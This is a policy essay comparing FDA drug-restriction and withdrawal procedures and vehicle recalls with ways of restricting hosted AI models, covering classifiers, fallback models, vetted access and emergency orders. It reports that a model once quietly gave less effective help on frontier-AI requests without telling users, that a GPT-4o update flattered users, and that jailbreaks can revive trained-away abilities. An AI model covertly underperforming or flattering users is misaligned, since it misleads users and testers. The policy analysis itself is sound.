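Avastin stayed on sale for cancers of the colon, lung, kidney and brain. The FDA doesn't control how doctors use an approved drug, so they could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and Medicare kept paying for that use. Genentech could no longer promote Avastin for breast cancer, and private insurers had a reason to stop covering it. European regulators reviewed largely the same trials and kept the drug approved for breast cancer in combination with paclitaxel.

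### How a REMS controls who gets a drug

A REMS, like the one that kept Avandia on sale in the United States, can go further by keeping the drug from patients unless other people have met certain conditions. Congress gave the FDA the power to require these programs in 2007. The mildest consist only of leaflets for patients or letters to doctors. In the strictest, the FDA can require training or certification for prescribers, certification for pharmacies, a register of patients, and proof of a safe laboratory result each time the drug is dispensed.

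The clozapine program had nearly all of these. Clozapine helps people with schizophrenia whose symptoms persist on other medicines, but it can cause severe neutropenia, a very low count of certain white blood cells that leaves patients vulnerable to fatal infections. According to the FDA (2025), prescribers and pharmacies had to enroll in the program, and prescribers also had to enroll each patient and report regular blood test results. Before dispensing the drug, pharmacists had to verify that the patient was enrolled and had an acceptable blood count.

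Each REMS has written goals, such as making sure that no one takes the drug without regular blood tests. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer must, at a minimum, report on whether the program is meeting its goals 18 months, three years and seven years after it starts. These reports typically combine surveys of what doctors and patients know, records of the checks, and counts of the harm the program is meant to prevent. The FDA reviews them and can then tighten, loosen or end the program. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug.

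### Lotronex and Tysabri return to the market

Two drugs came back from withdrawal or suspension under restrictions of this kind, before REMS existed. The FDA later turned both programs into REMS.

The FDA approved Lotronex in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome and diarrhea. In trials, about 2 in 1,000 women who took it developed ischemic colitis, a loss of blood flow to the bowel, within three months. The FDA and the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, tried a stronger label and a patient leaflet that August. By November, the FDA had reviewed 49 reports of ischemic colitis and 21 of severe constipation, some of which had ended in surgery or death. Glaxo Wellcome withdrew the drug that month.

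Some women with irritable bowel syndrome had found that only alosetron let them leave the house with confidence. This made withdrawing the drug a harder decision than it had looked for a condition that doesn't kill people. Many of the women wrote to the FDA, and a group of patients campaigned for the drug's return. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it back at half the original starting dose, for women with severe symptoms who had tried other treatments without success. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it, and patients had to sign an agreement about the risks. Pharmacists could fill only paper prescriptions that carried a special sticker.

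About 29,000 people took Lotronex in the nine years after its return, a small fraction of the number who had taken it in its first nine months. The reported rate of ischemic colitis was about one case per 1,000 patients a year, well below the rate in the trials. Some of that improvement may be real, because patients took a lower dose and were told to stop at the first sign of trouble. But doctors don't report every case, whereas trial staff look for them. Total harm probably fell mostly because fewer people took the drug.

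Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug from Biogen Idec and Elan, had a stronger case. In a two-year trial it cut relapses by about two-thirds compared with placebo. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and the companies suspended sales the following February after two patients developed PML, a brain infection that often kills or disables. A search through the trial participants found a third case, for a total of three among about 3,100 people, or about 1 in 1,000. Patients told the FDA's advisers that they would accept this risk, and in March 2006 all 12 advisers voted to bring the drug back. It returned that summer under a program called TOUCH. Only enrolled centers could give the monthly infusion, and a nurse had to go through a checklist of possible PML symptoms before each one. Doctors had to reassess each patient regularly and reauthorize treatment.

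A checklist can catch PML early but can't prevent it, and cases continued to occur. By the end of February 2012, there had been 212 confirmed cases among about 99,600 patients worldwide, and 46 of the people with PML had died. The rate of 2.1 per 1,000 was twice the original estimate, partly because people were taking the drug for longer.

Tracking patients also let researchers work out who was in danger, because they knew how many people had taken Tysabri and for how long. Among patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, the risk was about 1 in 11,000. It was about 1 in 90 for those who had the antibodies, had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on Tysabri for more than two years. Doctors could now give the drug to the first group with little worry and consider alternatives for the second. A permanent withdrawal would have prevented the 212 infections,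 but nobody would have learned that most patients could take Tysabri fairly safely.

### Whether the programs work, and what they cost

The overall record of REMS programs is much less encouraging. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department examined 49 of them and found that the FDA judged only seven to be meeting all their goals. Nearly half the manufacturers' reports lacked information the FDA had asked for. The inspector general concluded that the FDA had no reliable way to measure whether the programs made drugs safer.

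Certification can also become a formality. Fast-acting fentanyl products can stop the breathing of people who aren't used to opioids, so their REMS was meant to limit them to opioid-tolerant patients. Researchers at Johns Hopkins obtained the program's assessment reports and showed in 2019 that between 35% and 55% of patients weren't opioid-tolerant. Doctors and pharmacies had enrolled, but the program lacked the most important check, on patients' opioid tolerance. The reports contained evidence of this failure, but the FDA had been slow to act on it.

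Clozapine's program had the opposite problem, because it made a drug that patients needed harder to get. For people with severe schizophrenia, an interrupted supply can itself be dangerous. FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) gives the history. In September 2015 the agency approved a single program to replace the registries that separate manufacturers had run. Two months later it had to extend the certification deadlines to protect patients' access to the drug. A new version of the program caused similar problems in 2021, and the FDA stopped enforcing parts of it.

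The FDA began a full reassessment in 2023, using data from Brigham and Women's Hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Sentinel database that together covered 20 years. In November 2024 its outside advisers agreed that patients still needed blood tests, but concluded that doctors no longer needed the program's training or paperwork to use the drug safely. Patients and caregivers told them that the program sometimes made the drug harder to get. The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in February 2025 and formally ended the program that June.

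Clozapine was still dangerous when the FDA judged that a REMS no longer added enough protection beyond a boxed warning. The agency found that the risk of severe neutropenia was highest in the first months of treatment and never reached zero. But since the drug's approval in 1989, prescribers had come to understand the risk, and medical training now covered it. A regulator could lift a restriction on an AI model for a similar reason. If a model is restricted because it finds flaws in old software, the restriction loses much of its purpose once the owners have fixed those flaws, even if the model hasn't changed.

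### Tesla's software repair

Carmakers can now often repair cars with over-the-air software updates, which is the closest precedent for changing a hosted AI model's safeguards while people keep using it.

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports on the agency's review of 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were too thin, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three patterns:

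- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot gave drivers too much confidence and did too little to keep their attention.

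In December 2023, after talks with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla filed a recall covering about 2 million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts. Tesla made the warnings larger on some models, watched drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and applied stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that made it more obvious when the automatic steering had switched off.

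According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 90% of the cars by its first quarterly report and 98.8% by January 2026.

Coverage was therefore excellent, but within months NHTSA doubted that the repair worked. In April 2024 it opened a new investigation (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024) after 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The crashes included all three of the earlier patterns. When the agency's engineers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. The new setting for automatic steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off even while moving.

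Some of the 2 million cars will crash whatever the software does, so twenty crashes don't show that the update failed. To find out whether it had, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for those figures week by week. Tesla had complicated the comparison by sending out other updates around the same time, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall. If crashes fell, it would be hard to tell which update caused the drop.

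Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had a similar problem after a December 2025 recall, in which it updated its software because the cars could pass school buses whose red lights were flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 of the cars in November 2026 and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the repair complete. A year of extra driving could partly explain why most came later, but if the repair had worked, there should have been few incidents or none after it.

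### Deployment corrections for AI models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out a comparable range of measures for AI in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They took many of the individual measures from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating models for extreme risks. They thought that testing before release would miss some dangers and that users would find ways of making a released model more capable, so a developer should be able to restrict access quickly, for all users or some, and to all of a model's functions or some.

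The measures for restricting or withdrawing an AI model fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how much anyone can use the model, restrictions on its abilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, and might, for example, let outside auditors retrain a model but no one else. Most of the measures have a rough equivalent among those for drugs and vehicles.

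| Drug or vehicle measure | Closest measure for an AI model | Main weakness for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning on the label | Usage policy, or a published account of the model's faults | Malicious users ignore it |
| Limit on dose or pack size | Cap on requests per hour | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Removal of one approved use | Classifiers that block some requests or pass them to a weaker model | Honest users get blocked, and jailbreaks may still work |
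| Certified prescribers and enrolled patients | Identity checks, or access for vetted users only | Attackers can steal accounts, and many honest users are left out |
| Repair of a faulty part | A new classifier, or retraining to remove an ability | The ability may survive out of sight |
| Refitting an older part | Return to an earlier version | Users lose the improvements, and the old version may share the fault |

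O'Brien and colleagues admit that a common kind of retraining, based on people's ratings of the model's answers, doesn't really remove a dangerous ability. The retraining steers the model away from using the ability, but a good enough jailbreak may bring it back. Returning to an earlier version is more dependable if that version never had the ability. Rolling back worked well for OpenAI in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users.

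Much of the framework concerns preparation. A developer should decide in advance what would trigger each measure and who can order it, and should state in its customer contracts that it may restrict the model. Hospitals, power companies and other critical users need a fallback, such as a weaker model or human staff, or the developer will hesitate to act. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

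One of their imagined cases exposes a weakness in vetted access. A company considers closing its model to everyone except trusted customers. It decides against this because attackers, using another firm's leaked model, could break into the trusted customers' accounts and carry on from there. A REMS doesn't face this problem to the same degree, since its main purpose is to stop careful people from making mistakes. An AI developer also has to keep out people who are trying to get in. (All of this assumes a hosted model, and O'Brien and colleagues regard most of their restrictions as unenforceable once anyone can download the weights.)

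### Classifiers and the fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic now uses several of these measures at once on Claude Fable 5, which returned to the market after the June 2026 order. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request and the files, search results and other material the model reads. If they detect offensive hacking techniques or certain kinds of biology, a weaker Claude model may answer instead, and the user sees a notice. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5 also sends some requests to weaker models.

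This resembles the removal of Avastin's breast cancer use, but with stronger enforcement. A biologist can't simply override the classifier the way a doctor could ignore the FDA's decision about Avastin. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the request then stays blocked until they edit it or choose a weaker model. Tesla's drivers, by contrast, could switch off part of the repair.

Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, and there are bound to be many. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model receives a million biology requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will flag 95 malicious requests and about 20,000 honest ones, so only about one in 210 flagged requests is malicious. Refusing every flagged request would annoy a lot of students and doctors, but a decent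 answer from the weaker model will satisfy many of them.

Early versions of the classifiers flagged far too many requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If the update in the invented example removed 85% of the false alarms and missed no additional attacks, about one in 33 flagged requests would be malicious. But the 85% figure measures only how much less often the safeguard stepped in. To judge whether the change was safe, a regulator would also need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

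Customers were pushing for fewer interruptions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Clozapine patients had few alternatives when the REMS hindered their access to the drug, but AI customers can switch to a competitor. A developer that restricts its model when competitors do not may therefore lose business for little gain in safety.

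Users also have to know that a restriction exists. In June 2026, Anthropic's technical documentation for Fable 5 disclosed that the model would detect requests about developing frontier AI models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, a comment on Wired's report, that Anthropic apologized after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible. The hidden restriction was like a pharmacist giving a patient a weaker pill without saying so. It might have been harder for attackers to work around, but honest users would have relied on bad answers, and outsiders testing the model could have underestimated its abilities.

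### Access for vetted users only

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, from the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model would go instead to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defense before attackers had anything similar.

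According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which partly addresses the worry about stolen accounts. The benefits were large, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need such abilities, so the program was reaching fewer than one in 500 of them.

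On June 2, Anthropic said it would release models of this class more widely once it had highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Within ten days it had put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release behind its classifiers. The safeguards may have been nearly ready by June 2, but Anthropic had published no test that they had to pass, and it alone decided they were good enough.

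OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 that month began with a request from the government. Two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. The preview opened on June 26 to about 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. (Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the safeguards under which Fable 5 would return.)

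OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited hacking requests. Classifiers check answers as the model writes them, and in riskier cases they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether these measures stopped misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. It also argued that government control over access kept good tools from defenders and shouldn't become the norm.

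The restriction lasted less than two weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, and OpenAI opened it to the public on July 9. A source described this to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied that any permission was necessary and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

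### What a REMS would add

In some respects these AI measures are stricter than a REMS. A pharmacist checks a patient's blood count before dispensing pills but has no control over how they are used afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI screen the model's use continuously and can change the rules quickly. Vetted access may also be harder to get around than the fentanyl program was, if the developer checks who its customers are.

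But a REMS is a legal condition of sale with published terms, so any doctor can find out what certification requires. For GPT-5.6, the government approved customers case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the criteria were unclear. An excluded company therefore couldn't know what to change to gain approval.

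A REMS also sets dates on which the manufacturer must show the FDA whether the program is working. The government tested GPT-5.6, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced when outsiders would assess its restrictions or what results would lead it to tighten or end them. The FDA's experience suggests that a timetable alone has limited effect, since manufacturers submitted incomplete reports and the agency tolerated programs that missed their goals. Still, a system that required continued checking produced both the data that exposed problems in the fentanyl program and the reassessment that led to the lifting of clozapine's restrictions.

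The FDA's intervals would be too long for AI, because most customers might have stopped using a model before its first report at 18 months. A regulator could ask for the first report after three months, and another whenever the developer substantially changed the safeguards. Each report could give the share of outside testers' attacks that succeeded, the share of legitimate requests that the classifiers blocked, and the number of vetted accounts that had been misused or stolen. The terms could set thresholds in advance for widening access and for ending it. After the August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, for instance, testers would repeat the same attacks, and the developer would have to restore the old classifier if many more of them succeeded.

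Drug law also forbids manufacturers from using the strictest REMS conditions to block or delay generic competitors. A similar rule would matter for AI, because safety restrictions can protect a developer's business as well as the public. Fable 5's classifiers cover both some of the work needed to build rival frontier models and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. There may be good safety reasons for both restrictions (a copy could lack the original's safeguards, for example), but the developer shouldn't be the only one to judge those reasons.

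## Notice, hearings and emergency orders

A company that disputes a regulator's case wants a chance to argue before it loses sales, while people the product might hurt want it removed first. Under the ordinary procedure for US drugs, the product stays on sale during the dispute, so a mistaken proposal does little damage but a correct one may take years to protect anyone. An emergency order removes the product before the dispute is heard, which protects people sooner but harms the company and its customers if the regulator is wrong.

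### The ordinary route for a drug

To propose withdrawing a drug's approval, the FDA's drug center first publishes a notice that states its grounds and offers the company a hearing. Under the FDA's 1985 *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*, the company has to request the hearing within 30 days of the notice and file the studies it relies on within 60 days of the notice. If the dispute is about effectiveness, only well-controlled trials count, and the company has to include the unfavorable ones.

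To get a hearing, the company must identify specific facts that are genuinely in dispute. If it can't, the commissioner may decide the case on written submissions alone. Drug center staff who recommend refusing a hearing can't advise the commissioner on that recommendation, because they are on one side of the dispute. Courts can also overturn a refusal, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2025 in a case brought by the drug company Vanda, according to Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), a law firm's analysis. That case was about approving a drug, but FDA-run hearings apply to withdrawals as well.

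If the FDA grants a full hearing, a presiding officer takes evidence and writes an initial decision, which either side can appeal to the commissioner. The company can challenge the commissioner's final order in a federal court of appeals, but doing so doesn't automatically suspend the order. For Bayer's poultry antibiotic Baytril, nearly five years passed between the FDA's proposal in October 2000 and its final order in July 2005, and farmers could use the drug throughout.

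The FDA has much firmer deadlines for approving drugs than for withdrawing them. It has 180 days for its first review of an application, according to the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*. Under the 1985 rules, a hearing on a refusal to approve a drug must normally start within 90 days after the period for requesting one ends, but a hearing on a withdrawal need only start "as soon as practicable". A company already selling its drug gains from delay, so it has less reason than an applicant to press for speed.

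### Makena's 914 days

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, after a trial in which women who took it had fewer preterm births. The approval required the company to run a second trial to find out whether the drug made babies healthier. That trial, nearly four times as large, found no significant effect on babies' health or on births before 35 weeks.

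Drugs with accelerated approval had a quicker withdrawal procedure even then. The company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). The hearing took place before a panel of outside advisers. *Accelerated Removal* (Gaffney, 2024) compares Makena's timeline with that of Pepaxto, a cancer drug that the FDA withdrew under the reformed procedure.

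| Step | Makena | Pepaxto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmatory trial data published or sent to the FDA | March 8, 2019 | May 7, 2021 |
| First advisory committee | October 29, 2019 | September 22, 2022 |
| FDA proposes withdrawal | October 5, 2020 | July 7, 2023 |
| Company files its evidence or appeal | December 4, 2020 | August 4, 2023 |
| Hearing or meeting | October 17–19, 2022 | October 2, 2023 |
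| Final order | April 6, 2023 | February 23, 2024 |
| Days from proposal to order | 914 | 232 |

The FDA took 914 days to withdraw Makena, more than four times the 207 days it took to review the drug for approval. The 207 days exclude its review of an earlier, unsuccessful application. About 80% of the 914 days passed before the hearing began. The FDA took more than eight months to grant the hearing after the company, Covis, filed its evidence. Witten, the FDA official who presided, then spent a year settling disputes over documents, the questions for the panel and who should sit on it. The pandemic also took up much of the agency's attention.

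Covis agreed that the second trial had failed to verify a benefit. The law allowed the FDA to withdraw the approval for that reason but didn't require it to, and Covis argued that it shouldn't, because the drug might still work for women at higher risk. The second trial had enrolled most of its patients outside the United States, and they were at lower risk than the women in the first trial. FDA staff looked in both trials for a higher-risk group that benefited and didn't find one.

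The long procedure did produce a firmer result. The first panel, in 2019, favored withdrawal by only 9 votes to 7, while the second voted 14 to 1 after hearing both sides at length. The panels had some different members, so the hearing may not explain the whole change. But the larger majority gave the agency stronger grounds for taking a drug away from pregnant women with few alternatives.

Covis could sell Makena throughout. In March 2023 it offered to withdraw the drug, with time for women to finish their treatment and for stocks to run out. BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA refused. According to the Pink Sheet's *Makena*, the agency's drug center preferred a formal order because it would be more certain than a promise to withdraw later and would remove the generic versions at the same time. The order took effect on the day the FDA announced it. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency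 had never before forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market, because earlier companies had all withdrawn their drugs once they knew an order was coming.

### What the 2022 reform shortened

The December 2022 reform replaced the old hearing with a meeting and a written appeal, but it came too late for Makena. A company can still ask for an advisory committee, but only if none has advised the FDA on the withdrawal. That rule saved the most time in Pepaxto's case, because a panel had already voted 14 to 2 that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits.

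The reform doesn't explain all of the difference between 914 and 232 days. Patients on Pepaxto had died sooner than those on the comparison treatment, which made the case more urgent. Its maker had also stopped selling it, so the company earned nothing from delay, and only four members of the public commented. Congress set no deadlines for the new steps, and Gaffney doubts that the law gives the FDA much power to speed up withdrawals.

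Congress also did not shorten the time before the FDA proposes a withdrawal. Nineteen months passed between Makena's trial data and the FDA's proposal to withdraw it. For Pepaxto, the gap was 26 months, more than three times as long as the formal proceedings. Changing hearing rights would not shorten this period, so a regulator that wants faster withdrawals has to decide faster whether to propose them.

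### Phenformin and the imminent-hazard power

The imminent-hazard power lets the health secretary suspend a drug before a hearing if the drug is too dangerous to leave on sale in the meantime. The secretary must make that decision personally rather than delegating it to the FDA.

The one well-known use of the power was against phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause lactic acidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976, FDA advisers unanimously recommended removing the drug. In April 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned the secretary to suspend it. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May and scheduled hearings for October, but on July 25, before the hearings took place, the secretary suspended phenformin's approvals and gave the companies 90 days to end general sales.

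Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep the drug. The opinion of the federal judge, Corcoran, in *Memorandum and Order*, sets out the five things the secretary had considered:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary procedure ran its course
- how likely that harm was
- what immediate removal would do to patients already taking the drug, given the other treatments available
- how likely the ordinary procedure was to end in withdrawal anyway
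- whether something short of suspension would protect the public

The FDA estimated that phenformin would kill between 4 and 60 patients a month. The ordinary withdrawal procedure could take another six to twelve months, during which as many as 700 people might die. The estimates were rough, but even the lowest meant about one death a week.

The doctors and patients argued that the hazard wasn't imminent, because much of the evidence had been available for a long time. Corcoran held that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely before the ordinary procedure could realistically finish, even without a sudden crisis. He also allowed the 90-day phase-out and a scheme to keep supplying the few patients who needed the drug, although the law mentions neither.

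This definition is useful for AI because it ties the emergency power to the length of the ordinary procedure. The slower the hearings are, the more dangers count as imminent. A legislature that gave developers long hearings would therefore also expand the grounds for emergency orders.

The emergency route was still not very fast. Six months passed between the petition and the end of general sales, which came 18 days after the date set for the ordinary hearings to begin. (Those hearings would only have been the start of a longer process, of course.)

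Phenformin was the only drug removed under this power, according to the James Lind Library. The power is rarely used partly because the secretary has to take personal responsibility for cutting off patients' treatment before anyone has tested the evidence at a hearing. Milder measures are also usually available. When the Health Research Group asked for a ban on two anti-inflammatory drugs, Secretary Margaret Heckler chose stronger labels instead, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. But the main reason is probably that companies tend to withdraw a drug when the FDA asks them to.

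### A vaccine suspended in a day

Vaccines and other biologic products come under a different rule, with a lower threshold and a more junior decision-maker. The FDA needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a product isn't safe for all its intended uses and is therefore a danger to health. The commissioner has delegated the decision to the head of the agency's biologics center.

On August 21, 2025, the FDA asked Valneva whether it would stop distributing Ixchiq, its vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. Valneva didn't say that it would, and the FDA suspended the license the next day, by telephone and then by letter. In the letter, the FDA (2025) cited 32 reports of serious illness after vaccination, including three deaths. It gave Valneva ten working days to ask for a delay in the next step, withdrawing the approval.

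Prasad, the center's director, gives a timeline in *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6* and explains why a stronger label, which the center had approved 16 days earlier, was no longer enough. Four more reports of serious illness had come in. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose only known illness was high blood pressure, which suggested that the danger wasn't confined to the old and frail.

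The reasons are public, so anyone can check them, and they have a weak point. For travelers aged 12 to 64 who spend six months in an area with a severe outbreak, Prasad's memo estimates that every 100,000 doses would prevent 41 hospital stays and cause 485 serious side effects. But the reports and dose estimates in the same memo give a rate of about 21 serious events per 100,000 doses in people under 65. If that were the true rate, the vaccine would do more good than harm on such a trip. Prasad notes that reports usually miss many cases and that the benefit figure assumes the vaccine is 97% effective, which no trial had shown. He may well be right overall, but the conclusion for this group depends on how many cases the reports missed, which a hearing could have examined.

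Valneva never got a ruling on the suspension of its license. The FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026) reports that the company asked the agency to revoke the license in January 2026. Morgan Lewis had predicted that sudden suspensions would give the FDA strong leverage to get companies to comply voluntarily, though the firm also thought courts might be receptive to a challenge.

### Why companies withdraw "voluntarily"

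Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' one-time gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how the FDA gets a company to comply without issuing an order. Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment, and in June 2025 Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who cannot walk. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for another disease. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys that day, and the company refused.

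Sarepta said it had found no new danger to younger patients who could still walk. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) called the refusal highly unusual. The FDA could have tried to force the product off the market, but that can take months or years, so it normally asks companies to act voluntarily, and they almost always agree.

Sarepta held out for four days before agreeing to the FDA's request. Its chief executive said that the company needed a "positive working relationship" with the agency (Beaney, 2025). On the day of the request, the FDA had also halted Sarepta's trials for the other disease and revoked a designation meant to help the company develop more products from the same technology. The FDA had safety reasons for both steps, but they also showed Sarepta how much of its future depended on the agency.

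Shipments of Elevidys for patients who could walk had resumed by July 30, after investigators concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). In November the FDA limited the drug to patients who could walk, added a boxed warning, and required a study of about 200 people. Sarepta had been partly right, since the full halt was broader than the restriction the FDA later chose. But the halt was short, and it protected children while the agency investigated a death the drug might have caused.

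This informal route is fast, and the company avoids a formal finding against its product. But the request doesn't have to meet any legal test, there is no hearing, and nobody can appeal a decision that is officially the company's own. Patients who want the product have no say. An AI developer would be in much the same position if it depended on the government for contracts, export permission or early approval of its next model.

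### How NHTSA reaches a contested recall

NHTSA goes through more stages before it can order a vehicle recall:

1. Staff screen drivers' complaints and manufacturers' reports for patterns.
2. In a *preliminary evaluation*, which the agency has traditionally aimed to finish in about four months, investigators ask the manufacturer for its records and its explanation.
3. In an *engineering analysis*, with a target of about a year, they inspect and test parts and compare failure rates with those of similar vehicles.
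4. If they find a defect and the manufacturer won't act, the agency sends a letter requesting a recall.
5. If the manufacturer still refuses, the agency publishes an initial decision and holds a public meeting.
6. The agency's head can then issue a final decision and order the recall, which the manufacturer can fight in court.

A manufacturer can delay a recall for a long time by refusing to conduct it. NHTSA began investigating airbag inflators made by ARC Automotive in 2015 because some had exploded and thrown metal at drivers. It requested a recall in April 2023, ARC refused, and the agency issued an initial decision that September covering about 50 million inflators. The agency was still revising that decision in the summer of 2024.

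NHTSA has no general power to suspend sales of a car during an investigation. The Obama administration asked Congress for an imminent-hazard power in 2014 and didn't get it. But while a recall order is in court, the agency can make the manufacturer send owners a provisional notice that the government has found a defect and that the company disputes it. A similar notice could give businesses that rely on a disputed AI model time to prepare a substitute before any order took effect.

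### California suspends Cruise

California could act much faster against the driverless taxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, because they needed state permits. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, effective immediately. It found that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

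Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. In January 2024, a law firm Cruise had hired reported that staff had tried to, but that connection problems probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise had verbally mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but didn't find that staff had meant to deceive the department.

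Intent matters less for an emergency order than for punishment. One crash, started by another driver, was weak evidence about the safety of a whole fleet. But a regulator that can't rely on a company's account of a crash can't safely leave the company's cars on the road during an investigation, since most of the evidence comes from the company. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that left a dangerous test result out of a report, because only the developer has its usage logs. Concealment is also quicker to establish than danger, though, as in the Cruise case, it can depend on who saw what in a meeting.

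The department let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver behind the wheel, so the company could work on a fix. But it set no end date for the suspension. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Designing an emergency order for an AI model

Time matters even more with AI models than with drugs. A drug may sell for decades, so the 914-day Makena procedure took up a modest part of the drug's possible life. New AI models can replace old ones within months, so whether a developer may keep selling a model during a procedure that long would effectively decide the outcome. An AI law therefore needs firm deadlines both when the model stays on sale and when it is suspended.

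An official also has to be answerable for the order. The health secretary must personally decide whether a drug is an imminent hazard, which makes the power hard to use casually but leaves a technical judgment to a politician. In the phenformin case, the FDA's commissioner first sent the secretary a written analysis. An AI law could similarly require a recommendation from a testing agency and then a senior official's signature. Publishing the recommendation would make it harder to suspend a model that the testers thought safe.

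The five phenformin criteria would make a good outline for the written reasons. The official should also name the exact model versions the order covers and state what the developer has to do to get it lifted. Without those conditions, a developer may not know whether to repair a classifier, retrain the model or give up on it.

The right amount of notice depends on who would lose access. Phenformin patients needed time to change treatments, and a hospital whose records system depends on a model may need time too. But if everyone gets notice, attackers can rush to use the model before it is withdrawn. One solution is to cut off the general public within hours and let identified critical users continue for a few weeks under closer monitoring, much as the secretary allowed some patients to keep receiving phenformin.

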